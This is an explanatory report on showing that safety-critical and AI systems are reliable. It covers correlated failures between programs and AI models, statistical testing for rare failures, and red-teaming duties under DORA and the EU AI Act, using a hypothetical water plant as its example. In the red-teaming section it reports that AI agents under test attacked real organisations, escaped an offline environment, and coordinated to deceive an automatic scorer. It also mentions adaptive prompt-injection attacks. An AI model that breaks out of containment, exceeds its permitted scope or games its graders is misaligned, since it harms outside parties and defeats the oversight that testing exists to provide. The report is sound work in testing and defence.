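Engineers have long hoped to make software failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities worked from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases.

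Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For instance, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

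The use of students may limit how well the result applies to professionals, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. A more serious limit is that the experiment covered only one small program. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs and that voting might still be worthwhile.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Among 48 accepted programs, they found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced average failures per million cases from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology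 for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested groups of three or five AI-written programs on 224 programming problems. The groups achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model achieved less than 0.3 of it.

In practice, nobody can calculate the benefit in advance. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each failing once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the group fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour. Testers cannot determine which is true, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

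Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* develops a way round this for a complex program backed by a very simple one. Engineers estimate how often the complex program fails and, separately, how likely the simple one is to contain any flaw. They can multiply the two numbers because whether the simple program has a flaw does not depend on what happens to the complex one. This is a good reason to keep the water plant's limiter small. A small limiter does not solve the sensor problem, since even a flawless one will pass a bad dose if its reading is false.

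### Correlated errors between AI models

Operators might also use one AI model to check another, but the evidence, which comes mostly from language models, is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

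Adding more models does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That result rests on only 17 problems.

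Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that applies to any two checkers. If they err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. These models err so often that many of their errors would overlap by chance.

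For rare failures, the correlation matters far more. If a limiter fails one time in 1,000 and an analyser misses one in 10, a correlation of 0.05 makes joint failure nearly six times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. The small predictive models in plant controllers may behave differently from language models, but two controllers trained on the same three years of river data would both have learned from very few storms.

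### Whether a learned component can have an integrity level

IEC 61508 gives an integrity level to a safety function, such as blocking a dangerous dose, and the software inside it inherits that level. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the standard recommends development methods for the software but does not require the maker to show that it achieves the failure rate for that level. They think makers should demonstrate the rate as well.

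The argument against giving a learned component a level is that these methods were designed for software in which reviewers can trace requirements to particular lines of code. A trained model has no such lines, so a level might certify that training was well documented without showing much about how the model behaves. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI even for fault correction at levels 2 to 4. The argument for giving a level is that level 1 allows almost one failure in 10 demands, which a modest number of tests could support, and that engineers could devise equivalent methods for data and training. The case for a learned component is therefore plausible at level 1 but weak at levels 3 and 4, where neither the tests nor the methods are available.

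The international standards bodies have not settled the matter. Their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI used inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It distinguishes between AI technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs extra methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. The certification firm Nemko notes that the report is guidance and imposes no requirements.

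A technical specification, TS 22440, is to succeed it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new document keeps the same scope and includes details on machine learning. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives example applications. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

Operators can avoid the dispute by putting conventional safeguards around the AI, as the water plant does. Under IEC 61508, an ordinary control system needs no integrity level if the operator assumes it will fail dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The water company assumes one such failure a year. The limiter and analyser then have to provide all the protection, so a sensor they share with the controller is a serious defect.

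### For and against numerical targets

The best reason for using numbers is that they can show which fault matters most. At the water plant, multiplying the probabilities shows that the shared sensor's fault accounts for most of the risk, though it causes only one in 20 dangerous settings, and that a better limiter would be a waste of money. On a diagram alone, the plant's three layers of protection look safe. A published target also gives regulators and residents something more definite to dispute than the word "acceptable".

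The objection is that the inputs are often guesses. If there is one dangerous setting a year, a 5% share means one sensor-related event in 20 years, so the company could not measure that share before relying on it. The calculation also omits any hazard that nobody listed. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to the way industry uses HSE's criteria in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, and HSE describes its three regions as a conceptual model. A company that reports 0.00009 dangerous doses a year against a target of 0.0001 is claiming more precision than its inputs support.

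A rough number can still support a decision if the company tries a range of inputs. If the shared sensor causes 1% of the dangerous settings, the plant exceeds its target by a factor of 11. If it causes 10%, the factor is about 100. The company should fit a separate sensor in either case.

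## How much testing can show about rare failures

The most direct way to check a safety target is to run the system and count its failures. The hypothetical water plant is allowed one dangerous dose in 10,000 years, so if it meets that target, it will almost certainly have no failures in any test the company can afford. A count of zero is still evidence of safety, because a plant that failed often would probably fail during the test, and a longer test makes that evidence stronger.

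### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time it is needed, and no demand affects another. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants the largest p that is still believable, and by convention draws the line where that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

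p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 demands can state with 95% confidence that the safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that, in the classical sense, this confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

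| Claim about the water plant | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The analyser misses at most 1 dangerous dose in 10 | About 30 demands |
| The limiter lets through at most 1 dangerous setting in 1,000 | About 3,000 demands |
| The controller proposes at most 1 dangerous setting a year | About 3 years, or 315,000 decisions |
| The whole plant delivers at most 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 years | About 30,000 plant-years |

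Even if 200 identical plants pooled their records, the last test would take 150 years. The other three tests are feasible but present some difficulties. If the controller proposes one dangerous setting a year, the limiter would take 3,000 years to face 3,000 real demands, so engineers have to invent the demands and feed them in. The invented settings must resemble those the controller would really propose, and they must vary, because repeating one unrealistic dose 3,000 times would amount to a single test.

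A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A controller that averages one dangerous proposal a year has only a 5% chance of getting through three clean years. To have a 90% chance, it must average about one in 28 years. If a single failure occurs, the company needs about 4.7 years of evidence instead of three to support the same claim.

Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying their failure probabilities would avoid the need for 30,000 plant-years of testing, but only if the safeguards fail independently, which they don't if they share even one sensor.

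### The limit for very high reliability

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test flight software directly against a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. That requirement implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear on average. With ten copies, which they thought was usually the most that budgets would allow, it would take about 114,000 years. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

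Testing takes less time for systems that act slowly. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system acted once a day and testers could run each case in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula would give 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement. The water controller is also fairly slow, making a decision every five minutes. Its 30,000 plant-years contain about 3.2 billion decisions. At a tenth of a second per decision, one computer could simulate them in ten years, and 1,000 computers could do it in less than four days.

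The water company therefore faces bigger obstacles than computing time. It would need a simulated river that behaves like the real one, even in storms nobody has recorded. It would also need a dependable way to tell which of 3.2 billion doses were dangerous. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with almost no idea of the rate and then sees t years without a failure, the probability of a further s years without one is

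t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so fifty clean years at the water plant would give only even odds of another fifty. To be 99% sure that the next fifty years would be clean, the observer would need 4,950 clean years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice and past improvement, and found none of it strong enough to make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

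A program may well fail less often than once in a billion hours, but nobody can establish that by running it before it enters service.

### Counting what engineers already know

An observer who knows almost nothing is an extreme case. The water company knows that its limiter is a short program that reviewers have read line by line, and ignoring this would be wasteful. The usual Bayesian method for using such knowledge requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely know enough to supply one, and when failures are rare or absent, the details they make up can determine the result.

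Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partly specified prior. The version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars uses a design goal g (the failure rate the engineers aimed for), the engineers' confidence θ before road testing that they achieved it, and a lower bound on any real vehicle's failure rate. Many prior distributions fit these inputs. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim, so an unintended assumption cannot make the result too optimistic.

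When there are no failures, the worst case is simple. The car's rate is either exactly g, with probability θ, or only just worse than the bound b that the company wants to show. After n miles without a death, confidence that the car meets the bound is at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They imagined a manufacturer that aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and wanted 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as them.

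| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Classical (rule of three) | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% confident in the design beforehand | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% confident beforehand | 476 million |

The evidence needed to reach 95% confidence that a design is good depends on the starting confidence. Someone who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. Driving 69 million miles without causing a death is enough, because a car that met the goal would have a 99% chance of doing so and a car just worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance, a ratio of about 2.1. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs evidence 171 times more likely from the good car than from the bad one.

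Most of the final confidence in the 69-million-mile case was therefore there at the start. Anyone who began at 95% confidence would need no driving at all. To set the prior confidence, Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) looking at how many similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of safety faults. Such records are easier to find for a simple emergency-stop function than for a learned driving system. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that justifying prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars was an unsolved problem.

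However many miles the car drives, this method cannot support a claim that it is better than the design goal, g. The engineers have said how likely the rate is to be g or lower, but not how much lower. The most cautious prior consistent with that puts all the favourable probability exactly at g. Miles without a death can shift probability from the bad rate to g, but not to lower rates, because the prior gave those no probability. To claim a lower rate, the manufacturer would need separate evidence for it.

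After one death, showing a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with the strong prior, compared with 1.15 billion with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely. A car as safe as the engineers believed would hardly ever kill anyone, so one death counts heavily against their belief.

Suppose the water company is 90% confident that its plant would give one dangerous dose in a million years. By the same formula, it would need about 7,500 clean plant-years to be 95% confident of one dangerous dose in 10,000 years. That is a quarter of the classical figure, but 200 plants would still need about 38 years to accumulate it. The gain is more useful for the limiter. If reviewers are 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, about 830 clean demands, instead of 3,000, would support the claim of one failure in 1,000.

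### What Waymo's record establishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the classical calculation. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of people driving in the same parts of the same cities, and counts every crash involving one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault. The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and differences.

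| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |

This is strong evidence about injuries on city streets, because chance could not plausibly produce a difference of more than 800 crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without the adjustment.

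An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It compared crashes up to the end of 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving self-driving cars, whereas people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The judgements were subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and the mileage came from Waymo because no national rule requires companies to report it.

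Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's robotaxis had slightly more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was small.

Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely if fatal crashes are much like those that injure people.

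The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure. The record also includes little driving in snow, since the cities it covers get little of it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

Other critics, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), question the comparison itself because robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%. The airbag figure is a good answer because airbags inflate in empty cars too.

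In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each release. That reason is statistically sound, but it means the 82% is an average across past versions. Waymo uses separate checks before each release to decide whether the new version is safe enough.

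In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Simulating the dangerous cases

Testers can make rare events common in a simulator instead of waiting for them. At the water plant, storms account for about 0.1% of the controller's decisions. Suppose the controller sets a dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 storm decisions and never in fair weather. An ordinary simulation would produce one dangerous dose per million decisions. If the engineers set half the simulated decisions in storms, dangerous doses appear 500 times as often, so the final estimate counts each one as 1/500 of a failure.

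This is importance sampling. In general, the tester multiplies each failure by

(probability of the case in reality) / (probability of the case in the simulation)

and divides the total by the number of simulated cases. The answer is the same on average as in an ordinary simulation, but far fewer runs are needed.

Shuo Feng and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments, then corrected the results for how rare such behaviour is. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. A 1,000-fold speedup would reduce the water company's 30,000 plant-years to 30.

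The method depends on the simulator representing both the dangerous cases and their frequency accurately. A mistake in frequency is fairly easy to correct. If storms turn out to be twice as common as assumed, the estimate for storms doubles. A missing hazard is worse, because weighting can't show what happens in a case the simulator never produces, such as a pesticide spill in the river.

A simpler use of simulation is to replay accidents that have happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging evidence about deaths, of a kind that the road record cannot yet provide. But they cover only the kinds of crash that people cause, and a driverless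 car might also crash in ways that people don't.

### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Small errors can also provide evidence about large ones. Suppose the water controller's dose misses the ideal by more than 10% about 1,000 times a year, by more than 20% about 100 times, by more than 30% about 10 times and by more than 40% once. Each additional ten percentage points makes a miss ten times rarer. If misses of more than 60% are dangerous and the pattern continues that far, the company can estimate from one year of data that a dangerous dose will occur about once in 100 years.

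Engineers use similar reasoning to decide how high to build flood defences. This reasoning works if large errors are extreme versions of the small ones. A frozen sensor could cause an error of 80% on a day when nothing else had gone wrong, and no one could have predicted it from a series of small errors.

Rare failures are easier to study in language models, because a tester can often calculate the probability of an output without waiting for the model to produce it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues used this to estimate how likely a model was to respond harmfully to each test query, such as by helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew. By extending the trend, they could forecast the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many queries as they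 had tested.

Such a forecast would help an operator whose language model passes a trial of 10,000 queries and will then receive ten million. It assumes that the later queries are of the same kind as the test queries, so it would not hold if an attacker searched for the worst query or if engineers began to use the model in an emergency.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared extrapolation and importance sampling as ways to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Their models were small, and they specified the distribution of inputs exactly, which the operator of a real plant cannot do.

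Another kind of extrapolation, the reliability growth model, uses the intervals between failures as makers fix a product to predict when the next failure will come. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

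These models are useful for more frequent events. Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to 528 occasions over 51 months when Waymo's test cars handed control to a human driver. After correcting for each model's past errors, they put the typical distance to the next handover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They advise using such forecasts to plan tests, not to decide whether a car is safe. The latest software change could break the trend, and the forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure. Handovers are also a poor measure of safety because a company could reduce them by discouraging drivers from taking over.

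### Estimating each situation separately

An average over all conditions can hide the conditions in which a system performs worst. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate each separately. They then combine the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which a learned component runs on live data but does not control the equipment.

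They tested this on an image-recognition model that looks for people in photographs taken from cars. Across all conditions it found 65% of them.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure is precise but doesn't show the problem in fog. The estimate for fog is very uncertain because it is based on only 22 people, but an engineer now knows where to collect more data or restrict the system's use. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, the average didn't change, but by their measure the uncertainty was 21 times larger.

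Suppose the water plant's controller completes three years without a dangerous proposal, and storms are as rare as in its training data. The rule of three gives a bound of one dangerous proposal in 105,000 over all its decisions, but a much weaker bound of one in 120 for the 360 decisions made during the five storms.

The approach requires a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, which is doubtful if "fog" includes both thin mist and a thick bank. It also requires the system to know which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog became too favourable, and the effect was larger than in a category with plenty of data. Finer categories help keep the failure rate constant within each one, but they require much more testing. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, and showing a failure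 rate of no more than one in 1,000 in each would take about three million failure-free trials.

### Why past evidence loses value

Each of these calculations applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. When suppliers change the software or operators move it to new places, it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies.

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this problem in 2020. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support a claim of human-level safety, and the manufacturer then releases a new version of the software. If everyone is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The same figures apply if the company keeps the software and moves the car to another city.

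The new version needs more driving than the original car did because the engineers are only 80% confident that it is no worse than the original, whereas they were 90% confident in the original's design. A 20% doubt is large when the aim is 95% confidence. They could ignore the old miles and start again from the new version's design, but they would then have to justify 90% confidence in that design.

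If the supplier updated the water company's controller every three months, no version would run for three years. Pooling data from 200 plants would give three plant-years of operation in about five and a half days, but if those days fell in a dry summer week, the controller might not operate through a single storm.

The rule of three assumes that each result is independent, but consecutive decisions at a water plant are not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs may stay for a while in a range that the software handles badly, as they would during a long storm. One failure may corrupt the program's memory and make another more likely, or conditions may get steadily harder.

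Suppose the controller gets each storm either entirely right or entirely wrong. The 360 error-free storm decisions then amount to five trials. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, so the company could not rule out that the controller would mishandle nearly half of storms.

Salako and Zhao find that assuming test results are independent sometimes, but not always, makes a claim too optimistic. In some of their cases, a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. This is probably because a few scattered failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a run with no failures could mean that the system has not yet entered the conditions in which it fails repeatedly. They also warn that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, because even good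 results will eventually lower that confidence.

The water company can learn more from its test by counting storms instead of decisions, and by including plants on different rivers in different seasons. At five storms every three years, one plant would need about 18 years to go through 30 storms. Thirty storms without a dangerous proposal from the controller would support a claim that it mishandles no more than one storm in ten, provided that the supplier left it unchanged throughout.

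## Red-teaming: what is required, how it is done and what it proves

The rule of three assumes that a test resembles what the system will face later. That is reasonable for storms, but an attacker who wants to harm a town's water will try several ways into the plant and use whichever works. The controller's average performance on ordinary decisions is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's chances. Operators study attacks through red-teaming, in which testers search for weak points as an attacker would.

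A benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks and counts the results, which makes models easy to compare. But real attackers change their methods when one fails. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that attacks that adapt to a defence have beaten defences that had stopped every attack in earlier tests.

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contrasts this with a red-team test, which covers a whole organisation's people, procedures and technology. At the invented water plant, a penetration tester might find an old password on the supplier's update server. A red team would then test whether an intruder could use the password to alter the controller, whether the limiter would block the resulting doses and whether the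 night shift would notice.

### Who has to do it

The clearest legal duty is in finance. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), regulators require threat-led penetration testing, a form of red-teaming. The duty covers systemically important banks, the largest trading venues and insurers, the clearing houses and depositories behind securities markets, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Regulators can exempt a firm if its importance or risk doesn't justify a test, and they can add other firms. Firms must be tested at least every three years, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. The rules apply to computer systems in general, so testers attack a firm's AI only if it supports a critical function within the agreed scope.

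The second duty comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing. In the Act, that phrase refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models, not to failures that spread between organisations. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists red-teaming among the code's methods. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers that don't sign it must still meet Article 55 by other means.

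The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies to providers of these models and not to AI systems. If a supplier builds a large language model into a control-room assistant, the developer must test the model, but neither the code nor Article 55 obliges anyone to attack the finished assistant in a plant. Neither covers the water plant's small dosing model. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, they will require makers to protect such products against attack, but they do not prescribe a red-team exercise.

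For industrial operators, red-teaming is mostly recommended rather than required. CISA and its partners recommend it in one line of their guide, as part of an example about monitoring a system that forecasts maintenance needs, but they don't explain how to do it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of very large models to give the US federal government the results of their red-team tests. The main threshold for this requirement was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The order set no pass mark for the tests, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

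Federal testing has since been voluntary. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the administration says it has agreed a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but the administration had not published the text by mid-October 2026. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want the government to test models at the Commerce Department's AI centre and the national laboratories, and to admit universities and other outside testers. Some states are also considering outside checks. An order in California calls for exploring whether to require more independent oversight, and one in Oregon calls for drawing up criteria for third-party reviews (TechTarget, *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations*, 2026).

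### Choosing the attackers to imitate

An exercise starts by setting its scope and threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can already reach. The water company might choose a criminal gang with a stolen office login, a former contractor who still has access to the update channel, and a foreign state that can work on an attack for months. The gang might encrypt the control-room computers for a ransom, while the contractor could quietly change how the controller responds to muddy water.

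DORA requires at least three scenarios, which together must cover loss of service, corruption of data and leaks of information. An outside intelligence provider spends about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers to prepare them. All three harms are serious for a bank, but corrupted data is the greatest danger for the water company, because a false sensor reading can lead directly to a dangerous dose.

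The easiest way to weaken an exercise is to narrow its scope. Suppose the supplier refuses to let anyone attack its update server, and the company drops the server from the plan. The testers may then find nothing, although the contractor's route is still open. Firms covered by DORA must list all their critical functions and explain each one they leave out, so a regulator can at least see the omission. The water company could likewise list every arrow in its control diagram and explain each one it leaves out.

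### Who tests, and with what access

The company's own engineers know the plant best, but they may share the designers' assumptions and have reasons not to embarrass their colleagues. Outsiders are more independent but need time to learn how the plant works, and a team that knows only software might overlook the chemistry.

DORA allows a firm to use internal testers if the regulator approves, but every third test must use external testers. A team with both counts as internal. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may use people who don't meet these criteria if it addresses the added risk.

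The EU code also requires independent external evaluators for the models it covers. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer that hardly looked for one could also claim it.

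Johnson reports that in the United States, companies and the auditors they pick do almost all the testing. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress that his organisation had investigated one serious incident at OpenAI's invitation. Nondisclosure agreements keep its researchers from discussing parts of that work. METR may have done the work well, but outsiders have little reason to trust a clean result when a developer chooses its evaluator and limits what the evaluator can publish.

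The company also has to decide how much to tell the testers. With no inside information, they may spend most of their time getting past the office firewall and never reach the controller. Giving them diagrams and a login lets them test the later safeguards, but the result no longer measures how hard it is to get in. Under DORA, testers start from outside, and if they get stuck, a small control team inside the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. The final report has to record any leg-up.

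The main danger in red-teaming general-purpose models is that testers make too little effort to find out what the model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires methods that match the abilities of likely misusers, which can mean giving the model extra tools, more computing time or further training. Testers who use only the public chat window may miss what a determined group could do with the same model.

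### Attacking a copy of the plant

DORA tests run on live systems and, according to the European Commission's regulation, can cause crashes, outages and lost data. The bank doesn't tell its defenders about the test, since people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. Testers report at least weekly, and the head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens critical services.

A water plant should not take that risk with its chlorine. CISA and its partners advise operators to test AI on separate equipment first, then move to more realistic set-ups, including hardware in the loop, where real control devices run against a simulated process. The red team would attack a real limiter, analyser and pump controller connected to a simulated river, so a successful attack would affect the dosing of simulated water only.

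A copy never matches the plant exactly, since it may lack a forgotten modem or run newer software. The company could therefore split the exercise. Testers would show on the live network that they can reach the controller, without sending it a command, and carry out the rest of the attack on the copy. Someone in the plant's control room should know about the live part and be able to stop it. If the final report describes only tests on the copy, nobody has tested the route into the plant.

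When the attackers are AI agents, the test environment also has to keep them from reaching anything outside it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

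A water company that uses such agents as attackers should therefore run them on equipment with no physical connection to the plant or the internet, rather than rely only on instructing them to stay inside the test. When the exercise ends, the testers must remove what they installed and delete any passwords they collected, as DORA requires, because a real attacker could use them to get in more easily.

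### From findings to repairs

Testers then rate what they found. DORA reports must state how critical each weakness is, but the regulation sets no scale. Scales made for office computing may suit a plant badly, because a flaw that alters one sensor reading can seem minor to a computer specialist. The water company could rate each attack by how far it got:

| Result on the copy of the plant | Severity |
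|---|---|
| Testers read plant data but change nothing | Low |
| The controller proposes a dangerous dose and the limiter blocks it | Medium |
| The dose passes the limiter and the analyser closes the outlet | High |
| Badly dosed water passes the outlet, or testers keep the outlet shut until the town's tank is empty | Critical |

The ratings should be fixed before the exercise so that nobody can lower one after seeing the result. A report with forty findings rated low and no recorded attempt to reach the pump would suggest that the testers chose easy targets.

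DORA's timetable for the remaining work is detailed:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers' report | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
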